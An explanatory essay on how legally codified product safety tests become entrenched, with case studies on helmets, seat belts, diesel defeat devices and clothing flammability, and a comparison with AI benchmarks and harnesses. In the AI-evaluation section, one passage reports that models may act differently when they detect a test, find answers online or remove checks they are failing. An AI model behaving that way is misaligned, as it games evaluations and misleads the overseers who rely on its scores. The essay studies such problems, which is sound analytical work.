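# How test procedures written into product safety law become hard to change, and whether AI evaluations would too

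## What a codified test procedure is

A test procedure specifies the apparatus, conditions, steps and calculation used to measure a product. It becomes a codified test when a law or regulation requires it or attaches a legal effect to its result. A safety law can name an exact test and the score a product must reach, or it can set a general duty, such as that kettles must be safe, and leave officials and courts to judge each kettle on its merits. Codified tests apply to bicycle helmets, seat belts, car exhaust and building materials. Some become entrenched, meaning that they stay in force even though a better test is known, available and worth its cost. Whether tests of artificial intelligence would also become entrenched depends partly on what those tests consist of.

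### Hazard, test procedure, pass criterion, legal consequence

In an invented example, a country wants fewer scalds from electric kettles. The hazard is hot water reaching someone's skin after a kettle falls over. The regulator writes a test procedure in which a technician fills the kettle with 1.5 litres of water at 95 °C, stands it on a level steel plate, pushes it at the rim until it falls, and collects whatever runs out in the next ten seconds. The technician does this ten times. The pass criterion is that no fall may release more than 50 millilitres. The legal consequence is that shops may sell a kettle that passes but are fined for selling one that fails.

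Each of these can change while the others stay the same. If the regulator lowers the limit to 30 millilitres, only the pass criterion changes, and existing test rigs remain useful. If the technician must now push from the handle side, the procedure changes, and the 50-millilitre limit may become stricter or looser, because a kettle that leaked 40 when it fell on its spout may leak 70 when it falls on its lid. Parliament could replace the fine with a warning label and change nothing else. The hazard can also change. If most burns now come from toddlers who pull the cord and bring the kettle down from a worktop 90 centimetres high, the regulator learns little from ten gentle falls on a steel plate, however strict the limit.

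The American rule for bicycle helmets has the same parts. According to *Bicycle Helmets*, a Consumer Product Safety Commission publication, a technician straps the helmet to a dummy head with an accelerometer inside and drops it along a guide onto an anvil. The impact speed on the flat anvil is about 6.2 metres per second. A helmet fails if any sample shows a peak above 300 g, or 300 times the acceleration of gravity. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) puts the drop test and the limit in separate sections, and *16 C.F.R. § 1203.30* requires makers and importers to certify that their helmets comply.

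A test can miss its hazard altogether. The fire-safety scholar Brannigan, in *The Regulation of Technological Innovation*, gives the example of the 1999 Mont Blanc tunnel fire, which killed 39 people and began in a truck carrying margarine and flour. The rules classed liquids as dangerous by flash point, a measure of how readily they give off vapour that can ignite, and margarine is hard to ignite. Once alight, though, a full truckload releases about 900 gigajoules, compared with about 1,000 for a petrol tanker. An accurate flash-point test could therefore clear a cargo that was a serious fire hazard, although the comparison does not show that the two cargoes are equally dangerous, because Brannigan admits that he leaves out complications such as burning rate.

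### Who does what

Many tests begin in a standards body, a private organisation such as ASTM or SAE whose committees agree on technical documents. Following these documents is usually voluntary. *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026) explains that they get their standing from consensus among experts who represent manufacturers, buyers, users and regulators. Regulators often build on them because this lets an agency draw on private expertise and resources, according to ACUS (the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure). For example, Congress ordered the helmet rule in 1994, and CPSC derived the requirements in its *Safety Standard for Bicycle Helmets* from existing voluntary standards.

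The manufacturer designs the product, has a laboratory test it, and certifies that it complies. An accredited laboratory is one that a recognised authority has judged competent, and CPSC has an official list of accredited laboratories for helmets. Courts decide what the rule requires when the manufacturer and the regulator disagree.

A dispute over seat belts involved most of these parties. Under US Standard 210, the anchorage that holds a seat belt to the car must withstand a pull that rises to 3,000 pounds over thirty seconds, and then hold for ten more. The test applies the pull through a metal block that represents a human pelvis. Chrysler tested two of its models in November 1993 with the block against the seat back, and certified the cars in March 1995. That July, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) hired a private laboratory to test one of them. The laboratory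 placed the block forward of the seat back to keep the buckles and webbing from breaking, and an anchorage gave way after about 24 seconds, at 2,829 pounds.

Chrysler repeated the test with the block forward and got similar results. It did not dispute the measurement but argued that its placement was also permissible, and it refused to recall about 91,000 cars. NHTSA sued, and a federal district court ordered the recall without a trial. Chief Judge Edwards (1998) reversed that order on appeal in *United States of America v. Chrysler Corporation*. Neither the standard nor the agency's laboratory instructions fixed the position of the block, and NHTSA's own diagram showed it against the seat back. Because NHTSA had not given fair notice of what the test required, it could not force a recall of cars that failed it.

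NHTSA had never claimed that the cars were dangerous. US law lets it seek a recall either for a safety defect or for non-compliance with a standard, so it doesn't have to show a defect when a car fails the test. A car that passes the test can still have a safety defect.

A test can gain legal force in four ways. A legislature can write the kettle's ten-fall test into a statute. A regulator with delegated powers can put it into a regulation, either in full or by naming a standards body's document (incorporation by reference). A law can require only that kettles be safe, while officials list the test as one accepted way of complying. And where no law mentions the test, a scalded customer or the maker can still use its results in court as evidence of whether the maker took reasonable care.

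### Why regulators want a fixed test

Many properties have no numerical value until someone specifies a test method. Brannigan gives the example of ignitability, which no single test measures accurately for all kinds of object. The same wood catches fire far more easily as shavings than as a solid block. The result depends on both the sample and the method. A regulator who wants to limit ignitability has to choose a method, and two regulators who choose different methods can reach different results for the same product without either making a mistake.

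A fixed method also makes results repeatable. American carmakers certify their own cars and face penalties for getting it wrong, so they need to know that a government laboratory will get the same results as their own engineers. If a crash dummy is loosely specified, one laboratory's dummy may have a stiffer neck than another's, and the same car will produce different forces on the head. US vehicle safety law therefore requires standards to rest on objective criteria.

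A published test lets a firm find out early whether its design will pass, before it settles the design and pays for tooling. Chrysler, for example, ran its anchorage test sixteen months before it certified the cars. The firm also knows that its competitors face the same test. An official who judged each product by eye could be stricter with newcomers or importers, and this would be hard to prove. A common test also makes it easier to sell across borders. Under the European rules that Brannigan describes, a construction product that earns its rating in one prescribed fire test can carry the CE mark and be sold across the single market. This would not be possible if national authorities applied their own fire safety criteria.

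Enforcement may be the strongest reason. A judge can decide whether an anchorage broke at 2,829 pounds when the limit was 3,000, provided the procedure is complete, but a claim that a car is not safe enough leads to a dispute between experts. NHTSA lost because its procedure didn't specify where the block went. It had tried to cover such gaps with a general notice in 1991, which required cars to pass at every setting that a standard left unspecified, but Edwards found the notice too general for Chrysler to know the block's position from it. CPSC wrote a similar requirement into the helmet rule itself. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), a helmet must pass under every permitted combination of impact site, anvil, impact order and conditioning, so the agency may look for the worst case. A maker knows the whole range in advance, even if it doesn't know which combination the inspectors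 will pick.

Brannigan doubts that any of this ensures safety, because pass/fail tests encourage designs that only just pass. He argues that a material engineered to survive the 30-kilowatt burner of the European fire test might be a substantial hazard in a 100-kilowatt fire. He wants regulators with the expertise and discretion to examine each innovative product and decide whether the test still fits it. They would catch hazards that a fixed test misses, but their discretion would bring back the uncertainty from which Chrysler sought protection, and many agencies lack the necessary experts. Brannigan also observes that regulation works best where technology is stable. In those cases, the argument for a fixed test is strong.

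### What an AI evaluation is

An AI evaluation is a procedure for measuring what an AI system can do, or how it behaves, under stated conditions. A benchmark is an AI evaluation with a fixed task set and scoring rule. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, shows the main parts.

One AI evaluation uses small turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. Other evaluations use multiple-choice questions or open-ended assignments. A language model only takes in and produces text, so a game-based evaluation also needs software that gives the model the state of the game, turns its replies into moves and determines how much of its earlier work it can see on the next turn. Engineers call this software a harness or scaffold.

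Evaluators then score the results. A program can count moves or check a multiple-choice answer, but for longer answers evaluators often use a second language model as the grader, with a written rubric. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) to check such graders against human judgement on a representative sample. Scoring can go wrong even when the rule is clear. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a model that failed a task as written because it solved the customer's problem through a loophole in an airline's policy.

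Most evaluations also need a human comparison, because a raw score means little alone. For its comparison, ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play its games and took the median number of actions among those who finished each level.

The harness can greatly affect a model's score. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model's best score was 62.7% with a standard harness, in which it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. It scored 99.9% with a harness that preserved its hidden reasoning between turns and condensed long histories. At its low reasoning setting, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described a similar jump for an earlier model. Developers have an interest in the higher figure, but here ARC Prize, which owns the benchmark, published both.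 It treats the standard-harness score as a way to compare models through one neutral interface, and the higher score as a measure of how well a model does with the features its own developer designed for it.

Model rankings are also unstable. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) tested the same models on the same tasks with different scaffolds and found that the choice of scaffold could change the conclusions. With the scaffolds it observed, adding any number of similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model ranking by at most about 0.10.

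The pelvic block shows that physical tests also depend on their apparatus. A regulator could fix that problem by specifying a distance. Specifying one harness for every AI system is a harder choice, because a restrictive harness can lower a capable model's score.

AI models also differ from kettles in ways that affect testing. A helmet maker can read the whole drop test and the helmet still has to absorb the blow, but a model that has trained on a benchmark's questions may simply score higher on them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency, therefore launched a programme in 2026 that keeps its test data from developers, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Withholding the data is in tension with the fair notice that Chrysler was owed, though a regulator could perhaps publish the kind of task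 and withhold the items. Models may also behave differently when something in the input suggests a test, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns, and they sometimes find the answers online or remove the checks they are failing. Outputs vary from run to run even at settings meant to remove randomness, so evaluators have to repeat trials and report the uncertainty.

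A product safety rule has probably worked if every kettle on sale passes its test. But when every leading AI model gets nearly full marks on a benchmark, the benchmark is saturated, meaning it no longer distinguishes between them, and evaluators need a harder one.

AI evaluation is also a young practice. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST writes that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge", and it offers its own as voluntary. Abdu and Jacobs argue that other industries first agree on a standard and then use evaluations to check products against it, while in AI the evaluations come first and stand in for the missing agreement. Companies that sell AI also design many of the evaluations, and with so little consensus they can choose the ones that suit them. This criticism only partly applies to ARC-AGI-3, because an outside body runs it and labels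 both of its scores. But ARC-AGI-3 sets no mark that a model must reach, so a model that scores 62.7% neither passes nor fails, unlike a kettle in a product test.

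## When an old test counts as entrenched

A codified test, whatever its age, counts as entrenched only if a better one is known, available and worth its cost. A test that pushes kettles over could stay the same for fifty years without being entrenched, as long as it still identified the kettles that scald people and nobody had devised a better one. A test that became law two years ago may already be entrenched if laboratories can now run a clearly better one and the regulator has not changed the rule.

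Each condition excludes some old tests that only seem entrenched. A better test is known only if someone has specified it and shown that its results correspond more closely to real injuries. It is available if laboratories can get the apparatus and reproduce one another's results. Reproducibility matters because a regulator that adopts a vague procedure may lose in court, as NHTSA did against Chrysler. The better test is worth its cost if the gain to everyone, including the people who would otherwise get hurt, exceeds the full cost of switching, including equipment, training and the work of amending the law. Most disputes are probably about this last condition, because makers can document the cost with invoices, while the gain from preventing future injuries has to be estimated.

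The idea that people can get stuck with an inferior standard comes from economics, where scholars have argued about it for forty years.

### How an inferior standard can win and hold

The economic historian Paul David called a process path-dependent if remote events, including accidents, can strongly influence where it ends. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) made the typewriter keyboard the famous example. Christopher Sholes's 1867 machine jammed when keys were struck in quick succession, so he rearranged the letters by trial and error to reduce the clashes. Remington's mechanics had almost finished the QWERTY layout by 1873. David estimates that the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. Rivals had begun to build typewriters without the parts that jammed, and some of these had what David considers a more sensible keyboard, with the letters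 DHIATENSOR in the home row. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of these machines began to offer QWERTY too.

David's explanation starts with touch typing, which arrived late in the 1880s and used Remington's layout from the start. A typewriter was worth little to an office without typists who knew its keys. Each new QWERTY typist made QWERTY machines more attractive to employers, and each new machine made the skill more attractive to learn. Retraining typists was expensive and changing a keyboard was cheap, so the makers adapted to the typists. David concluded that the industry had settled too early on "the wrong system". *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?* (David, 1994) extended the analysis to organisations and conventions, and compared the codes that people in an organisation share with long-lived capital equipment. A test score works like one of these codes, since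 laboratories, buyers and inspectors all learn what 50 millilitres means.

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, the economist Brian Arthur (1989) showed how the same thing could happen with any technology that improves as more people adopt it. In his example, technology A has a payoff of 10 for its first adopter, and the payoff rises by 1 with every ten adoptions. Technology B's payoff starts at only 4 but rises by 3 with every ten. The first adopter picks A because its payoff is higher. That raises A's payoff slightly and leaves B's at 4, so everyone after that picks A too. If each technology had been adopted thirty times, both payoffs would be 13. After a hundred adoptions each, B's would be 34 and A's only 20.

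A always wins in this example, but in an earlier model the winner depends on chance. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagined two kinds of user, one preferring A and the other B, who arrive in random order. Suppose that the second kind prefers B by 2 units and that each adoption adds 0.1 to a technology's payoff. Once A leads by more than 20 adopters, its lead outweighs that preference, so every newcomer picks A, even those who prefer B, and the lead only grows. Early luck can therefore permanently decide which technology wins, and a small tax or subsidy will probably not reverse the result.

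In *Installed Base and Compatibility* (1986), Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner consider a group that already uses one standard and can only move to another gradually. They explain that those who move first bear a disproportionate share of the burden of being incompatible with everyone else. This can produce "excess inertia", in which the group stays with the old standard for too long. But a move also strands the people who still use the old standard, so the group can switch when it would have done better to stay, which they call "excess momentum". A regulator who adopts every new test as soon as it appears could make that mistake.

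A regulator can set a date after which every kettle must pass a new test, whereas no one could order every typist to retrain on a new keyboard layout on the same day. A common date removes the penalty for going first. If a codified test is nevertheless entrenched, the explanation must include a reason the regulator does not set such a date.

### Whether anything is really stuck

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, the best-known critics of this literature, accept in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that past choices constrain present ones but deny that this usually does harm. Sometimes the path is as good as any other. Sometimes it turns out badly, but nobody could have known this at the time, and leaving it would now cost too much. They see a failure only where people did not adopt a better arrangement that was known and feasible. For this they use the economist Oliver Williamson's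 word "remediability". Someone who claims that a market has failed must name a specific remedy whose benefits exceed its costs, including the costs of administering it and of getting everyone to agree.

This makes Arthur's table much less alarming. Adopters will start with B if they know all the payoffs, expect a hundred others to join them and will share in the later gains. A firm that owns B can also subsidise the early adopters and recover the money later. A can still win if nobody knows the payoffs, but then nobody has made an avoidable mistake. A's win counts as a failure only if somebody knows that B is better and fails to profit from this, while the adopters know almost nothing beyond their own immediate payoff.

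They also attacked the historical cases. David had cited a US Navy experiment in which August Dvorak's rival keyboard repaid the cost of retraining within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis (1998), in *Path Dependence*, report that Dvorak himself, then a Lieutenant Commander, supervised the study and that it was rigged in favour of his design. Other studies found little or no advantage. Sony's Betamax video format had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years, but VHS offered longer recordings and was outselling it by more than two to one by mid-1979, so Betamax's early lead did not lock the market in. Kay (2013), in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY*, argues that QWERTY and its foreign variants were efficient adaptations to their users' needs, and Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, still blame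 David's article for popular misconceptions about the keyboard. QWERTY is therefore a poor basis for any claim about safety tests, although the theory still shows how lock-in could happen.

The objection is weaker for law. In a market, someone can profit by getting people to switch to a better product, but an engineer who invents a better kettle test has much less to sell, because the law still requires makers to pass the old one. Liebowitz and Margolis write that they are "less sanguine" about avoiding lock-in "where law evolves from law". They also cite some evidence that points the other way, a study by Bruce Kobayashi and Larry Ribstein of the statutes through which American states created the limited liability company. It found that the states tended towards uniform provisions, but that the first version of a provision was not especially likely to become the standard one. However, the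 states could copy whichever version they liked, while a kettle maker has to pass the test the law requires.

### Ten makers and a better test

Suppose ten firms make kettles, and each owns a rig for the ten-fall test. A better test, which includes a fall from a worktop, needs a new rig that costs each firm $2 million. Switching would bring a total gain of $30 million. Each firm would get $1 million of this, perhaps through fewer lawsuits, and the remaining $20 million would go to people who avoid a scald.

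A maker that switched alone would pay 2 to gain 1, so none of the ten switches. If all ten switched, the rigs would cost 20 in total and the gain would be 30, a net gain of 10. The old test is entrenched if someone could arrange the switch for less than 10 and nobody does.

If the total gain is only 15 and the rigs still cost 20, switching loses 5. The regulator is right to keep the old, less accurate test, so the test does not count as entrenched.

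The ten makers are in a harder position than David's typists, who would all gain if they all moved together. Each maker would lose 1 even if they all moved on the same day, because most of the gain goes to other people, so they would oppose a deadline. They would welcome one if each got 2.5 of the 30 once all ten had moved, but less than 2 from moving alone. Nobody moves in either case, so the two look the same from outside. A common deadline is enough in the second case, but in the first the regulator must either overrule the makers or compensate them.

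Liebowitz and Margolis would ask why the people who gain don't pay for the switch. Those people could give each maker slightly more than 1 to cover its loss, at a total cost of a little over 10, and still be almost 10 better off. They probably don't because nobody knows in advance whose kettle will tip over. A regulator can act on their behalf, but this takes staff time, hearings and perhaps a lawsuit. The switch is still worth 6 if all that costs 4, but if it costs 12, the switch loses 2 and the test is not entrenched.

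Part of the 12 may come from a procedure that the legislature could simplify. The agency can't change that procedure, so it is right to leave the test alone. For the legislature, which could, the same test may be a remediable mistake. Whether slow procedure entrenches a test therefore depends on whose choice one is judging. Without this distinction, the objection would justify keeping every surviving test, because one can always say that replacing it must have cost more than it was worth. Liebowitz and Margolis don't go that far. They say that the world need not be optimal, and that the burden of proof lies with whoever claims that it could be improved.

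Whether an old test is entrenched also depends on timing. It makes sense for a firm to keep working machinery as long as running it costs less than buying and running something better. Suppose, though, that all ten rigs wear out in the same year and that a new rig of the old kind also costs 2. The better rigs now cost nothing extra, so the switch is worth making as long as the rule change costs less than the gain of 15. If the regulator lets the makers buy another set of old rigs at that point, the test has become entrenched.

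### Other reasons why a test might last

Nobody has these figures for a real test. An observer sees only that a test has lasted, and has to rule out other explanations before attributing this to any of the mechanisms of entrenchment.

The simplest explanation for an old test's survival is that it still works. Researchers can check this by comparing injuries from products that barely passed with injuries from products that passed easily. They can also run the proposed test on the same products. If both tests reject the same ones, the new test adds little. A high pass rate doesn't show that the old test works, because makers may have removed the hazard or merely learned how to pass.

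Another possibility is that everyone knows the old test is poor but there is no agreed replacement. ASTM E119, the American test of how well parts of a building resist fire, was an example in 2008. NIST's investigation of the collapse of 7 World Trade Center had found that it probably began when floor beams expanded at temperatures below about 400 °C. The fire test treats columns, girders and floor assemblies separately, so it does not capture how an expanding beam can push on the rest of the structure. Brannigan reports that NIST called the practice of relying on the test "deficient", but also said that the United States lacked the ability to study and test these effects. On that evidence the test was bad but not yet entrenched. Evidence that a replacement exists would include a written procedure, agreement between laboratories that have tried it, and preferably its use in another country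 or a voluntary rating scheme.

The new facility may well remain unbuilt because the law requires only the old test, but this is hard to establish. Liebowitz and Margolis discuss a similar claim, that electric cars would be better than petrol cars today if engineers had spent the past century improving them. They point out that nobody can refute this, because nobody knows what the engineers would have learned. Requiring that the better test be known and available excludes such claims, but it also excludes some real cases of entrenchment.

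An interest group may also defend the old test. Dvorak suspected that typewriter makers had conspired to suppress his keyboard, an explanation that David mentions and sets aside. Unlike the other explanations, this one is compatible with entrenchment, but the cause is different, and so is the remedy. The public record shows who opposed a change, but firms worried about the cost of equipment and firms that want to keep out a competitor may submit very similar objections. Comparing positions across firms and over time is more informative. If makers whose rigs are nearly worn out object as strongly as those that have just bought new ones, equipment is probably not the reason. If a firm drops its objection when its own stake changes but the safety evidence does not, its interest explains the objection better than its arguments do. Makers that refuse to move alone but support a common deadline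 have a coordination problem.

Williamson adds that politicians sometimes deliberately make a bargain hard to change so that the parties can rely on it, a point Liebowitz and Margolis mention in a note. Where this happened, the parties agreed to the rigidity as part of the bargain.

### Gaming the test

Gaming means designing a product to do well on the test instead of reducing the hazard the test stands for. It is easy to confuse with entrenchment, which is a failure to replace a test, because both end with a test that no longer protects people. Either can happen without the other, since firms can game a test in its first year and may not game an entrenched one at all.

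The main study, Cary Coglianese and Jennifer Nash's *The Law of the Test* (2017), examines how the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulated diesel emissions. The EPA used performance-based regulation, which sets the result a product must achieve and leaves the method to the firm. Policymakers like this approach because firms can look for the cheapest solution. According to Coglianese and Nash, the same freedom lets firms look for ways to pass the test while defeating its purpose.

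In the 1990s, makers of heavy-duty truck engines had to meet an emissions limit in a laboratory test. Coglianese's essay in The Regulatory Review, *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, describes how the test measured emissions at more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque and averaged the results. The engines passed, but after some time on the open road their onboard computers allegedly adjusted the fuel mix for better responsiveness, and emissions rose. In *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Nash put the excess at more than a million tons of nitrogen oxides, which help to form ozone pollution, and say it may have contributed to more than 4,100 early deaths. The EPA sued in 1998. The makers disputed that their software was an illegal "defeat device" but agreed to pay $83 million, then the largest settlement the agency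 had collected in an enforcement action.

Volkswagen did something similar for nearly seven years before it was exposed in 2015. Its software apparently detected when a car was connected to laboratory equipment, and on the road the cars emitted up to about 40 times the legal limit. Complying would have been expensive. Some diesel cars use urea to clean their exhaust, and a trade publication quoted by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, says that to fit the urea tank, the maker may have to alter the car's floor, retool a body panel and repeat the full crash certification. Volkswagen fitted a urea system to the larger Passat in 2012 but programmed it to use less urea outside the emissions test.

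Makers can game a test without concealing anything. When American carmakers first designed air bags, the mandatory test used a dummy the size of an average adult man. The air bags met the test as written and suited a body of that size, but they killed a number of children and smaller adults in otherwise minor crashes. Regulators later required dummies of several sizes, which suggests that this test was not permanently entrenched.

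A fixed test makes gaming easier. If the conditions never vary, engineers know exactly where the product has to perform well, and software can recognise those conditions. The firm can also spread the cost of gaming over many years. Suppose a hidden engine setting costs 5 to develop and brings in 1 a year through better fuel economy and higher sales. Over seven years the firm makes a profit of 2. If the regulator changes the test every three years, and the firm has to start again each time, it loses 2 on each attempt. A regulator who relies on one laboratory procedure also doesn't learn how the product performs in other conditions. The Volkswagen case came to light because a small non-profit group paid a university researcher to test two cars on the road.

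Changing the test does not end gaming, because the firm has the same incentive under the new one. In the example, a trick that costs 2 still pays within three years. Makers must also know the new test in advance to design for it fairly, and that knowledge helps those who want to game it. Truck engines and passenger cars faced different tests, but firms gamed both in much the same way, nearly twenty years apart. Coglianese and Nash recommend that regulators anticipate such responses and keep searching for evasion after a test is in place. On-road checks do this, and the helmet rule does so to a lesser extent by requiring a product to pass under every permitted combination of conditions.

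The diesel cases are good evidence of gaming but much weaker evidence of entrenchment. The road tests on the two Volkswagens show that another way of measuring emissions existed by then, but not whether regulators could have made it repeatable enough to enforce, or at what cost.

An old test can still become entrenched if manufacturers game it. If kettle makers learn to build kettles that leak little in ten gentle falls but badly in a kitchen, the gain from a better test may rise from 15 to 30 while the rigs still cost 20. The laboratory records would not show this, because every kettle would still pass.

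## Incorporation by reference

Safety rules often give only the title and date of a document that a standards body sells, instead of printing the test itself. This is called incorporation by reference, and it gives the outside document the force of law. The Code of Federal Regulations contains more than 9,500 such references to standards, according to Bremer's *Incorporation by Reference in an Open-Government Age*. Bremer researched the practice for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) and interviewed officials at twelve agencies. The Office of the Federal Register, which publishes federal rules, roughly estimates that the Code would be six or seven times as long if it printed everything it incorporates.

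Incorporation by reference saves regulators a great deal of drafting, but it ties the law to one version of a document that its authors keep revising.

### From a published edition to a binding one

Suppose a standards body publishes the ten-fall kettle test in 2010 and a regulator wants to make it compulsory. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Incorporation by Reference* sets out the steps. The regulator drafts a rule that identifies the test document by title, date, edition, author, publisher and identification number. It sends the draft to the Director of the Federal Register at least twenty working days before submitting the rule for publication, and puts a copy of the test on file. The Director checks that the document is eligible, that the people it affects can reasonably obtain and use it, and that the rule plainly makes it a requirement. Nobody at this stage assesses whether ten falls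 are a good test of a kettle. The Office of the Federal Register (2014) describes itself as "a procedural agency" and leaves that judgement to the regulator.

Once the rule takes effect, the ten-fall test binds kettle makers as if it were printed in full in the regulation. In 2015 the committee learns that toddlers pull the cord and adds a fall from a worktop to the test. The law still requires the 2010 test, because section 51.1(f) of title 1 of the Code limits an incorporation "to the edition of the publication that is approved".

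To adopt the 2015 edition, the regulator has to publish a notice, amend the Code, file the new text and tell the Director. The amendment usually requires notice-and-comment rulemaking, in which an agency proposes a rule, takes public comments and issues a final rule, with reasons, that courts can review. Until then, the 2010 test stays in force, although nobody has decided that it is better.

### Why American law fixes the edition

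The kettle rule contains a static reference, which means it refers to one dated edition of the standard. A dynamic reference would follow later editions automatically, so makers would have to pass the worktop fall test as soon as the committee published it. Federal agencies may not use dynamic references. Bremer defends this prohibition, although she thinks outdated references can endanger the public.

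Much of Bremer's case concerns who would make the law. Manufacturers sit on standards committees, and under a dynamic reference a committee vote would change what the government can punish people for. Bremer argues that this would in effect hand an agency's statutory authority to a private organisation, which the Constitution may not allow. A static reference avoids the problem because the agency has chosen a text that already exists. A dynamic reference would also bypass public comment, so nobody outside the committee could object before a new edition became binding. Scribner (2018) complains about frozen vehicle standards in *Comments of the Competitive Enterprise Institute*, a submission from a free-market advocacy group, but calls the prohibition understandable on these grounds.

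Firms also need notice of what a rule requires. Chrysler escaped a recall because NHTSA's text did not specify the position of one metal block. If the text could change whenever a standards committee revised it, a firm might have to prove which edition was in force on the day it built a product. Standards bodies revise on a schedule, and a new edition can be worse than the old one. Agency officials told Bremer that some revisions weaken a standard or move it away from the agency's purpose, and she concludes that an agency should judge each version for itself.

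Access to the text is a weaker argument for static references, because either kind of reference can make the text hard to get. When Bremer wrote, the ASTM toy standard cost $71, the international one about $210 and the European one about $379. A small toymaker would have to buy every new edition to know the law under a dynamic reference, but under a static one the publisher may stop selling the edition that the law requires. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, has said that employers struggle to comply once old standards become hard to obtain.

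These arguments support requiring an agency to review a new edition before that edition binds anyone, but they don't justify keeping an edition for forty years. Approvals could expire, as they did from 1979 to 1982, when the Office of the Federal Register approved incorporated material one year at a time while it reviewed all such material and the approval process itself. The Office found the yearly review "neither practical nor efficient" and went back to approvals without an end date. When a commenter proposed expiry dates again, the Office replied in 2014 that it has no power to amend another agency's regulations. A lapsed approval would leave a rule in the Code, and it would be unclear whether anyone could enforce it. The Office also has no authority to decide that a newer edition serves the same purpose as the old one, so each agency has to update its own rules.

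### The clothing flammability test

The US test for flammable clothing began as a voluntary document. A statute made it law by reference, and its text was later printed in a regulation. The test has been in force since 1954, so its history shows what a reference can fix in place and what happens after the reference is removed.

The Commerce Department's *Flammability of clothing textiles*, numbered CS 191-53, was a 19-page voluntary standard prepared with the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) and effective on 30 January 1953. Later that year Congress passed the Flammable Fabrics Act, which prohibited fabric "so highly flammable as to be dangerous when worn by individuals" and named CS 191-53 as the test for identifying it. The standard became mandatory when the Act took effect on 1 July 1954, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Clarification of flammability standard for clothing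 textiles (CS 191–53)*. When Congress later amended the Act, it included a savings clause that kept the old test in force. A note in the Code's *Standard for the Flammability of Clothing Textiles* calls the standard "previously unpublished", because the Code did not contain its text until CPSC added it in December 1975 as part 1610 of title 16. Until then, anyone who wanted to read the legally required test needed the Commerce Department's document.

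The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Standard for the Flammability of Clothing Textiles* (2008) sets out the current procedure. A technician cuts five strips of cloth, each 2 inches by 6, dries them in an oven, and clamps them one at a time in a metal frame that leans at 45 degrees inside a draught-proof box. If the cloth has a pile or nap, the technician brushes it first. A butane flame 16 millimetres high touches the strip near its lower end for one second. A cotton thread crosses the strip 5 inches further up, and when the fire burns through it, a weight drops and stops the clock. The burn time is the average for the strips, and if it is below the limit, the technician tests five more. The technician also tests cloth that has been dry cleaned once and washed once, in case cleaning removes a flame-resistant treatment, and the lower result counts. The burn time and the behaviour of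 the base cloth under any pile determine which of three classes the fabric falls into.

| Class | Plain fabric | Fabric with a raised surface | Allowed in clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, normal | 3.5 seconds or more | More than 7 seconds, or a quick surface flash that leaves the base cloth unburnt | Yes |
| 2, intermediate | Does not apply | 4 to 7 seconds, and the base cloth burns | Yes |
| 3, rapid and intense | Under 3.5 seconds | Under 4 seconds, and the base cloth burns | No |

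The official documents support part of the obvious criticism that the test passes dangerous fabrics. CS 191-53 opens with a note that the danger of burning clothes depends on how easily the fabric ignites, how fast and how intensely it burns, and the design of the garment. *Flammability of Clothing Textiles*, in the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations, reproduces the 1953 text, including the note's statement that the instrument can measure two of these, ease of ignition and speed of flame spread. A tight shirt and a loose robe of the same cloth therefore get the same result, and the heat the burning cloth gives off does not count.

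The limit on speed is also lenient. A plain fabric passes if the flame takes 4 seconds to climb 5 inches. At that pace it would cross a 60-centimetre shirt front in about 19 seconds, and flames generally climb faster up cloth that hangs vertically. CPSC exempts plain fabrics of 2.6 ounces per square yard (about 88 grams per square metre) or more from testing because it found that they pass so consistently. Many cotton shirts are heavier than that, and cotton burns, as the 1953 note also points out.

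The injury figures suggest that legal clothing still burns people. CPSC counted an average of 120 deaths a year from 2002 to 2004 in fires where clothing was the first thing to ignite. Hospital emergency departments treated about 3,900 non-fatal injuries a year, and a quarter of those patients were admitted, compared with 5 percent of patients injured by consumer products generally. The figures do not show how many of the garments would have passed the test, though most clothing on sale presumably would. Deaths fell from 311 in 1980 to 129 in 2004, but the pass criterion did not become stricter in those years, so something else probably explains the fall.

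A defender of the test can reply that Congress wanted to ban exceptionally flammable fabric, not to make all clothing resist fire. CPSC describes the standard as a minimum level of protection. The drying step also makes the test stricter, and in 2008 the agency refused a request to test cotton at normal humidity because testing it dry gives a greater margin of safety.

Whether the test is entrenched depends on whether a better one was known, available and worth its cost. The rules for children's sleepwear are stricter than the general clothing rule, and the 1970 proposal that led to them used a vertical specimen and repeated the test after 50 washes. Researchers could also measure the heat that fabrics give off, which the 45-degree test leaves out. Sandholzer and Vaishnav's *Review of Fabric Flammability Test Methods*, a National Bureau of Standards report, includes heat data for about fifty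 clothing and bedding fabrics and classifies them under CS 191-53 and a National Fire Protection Association standard. But there is no estimate of what it would cost to apply a stricter test to all clothing, or how many burns that would prevent, so nobody can say that the 45-degree test as a whole is entrenched.

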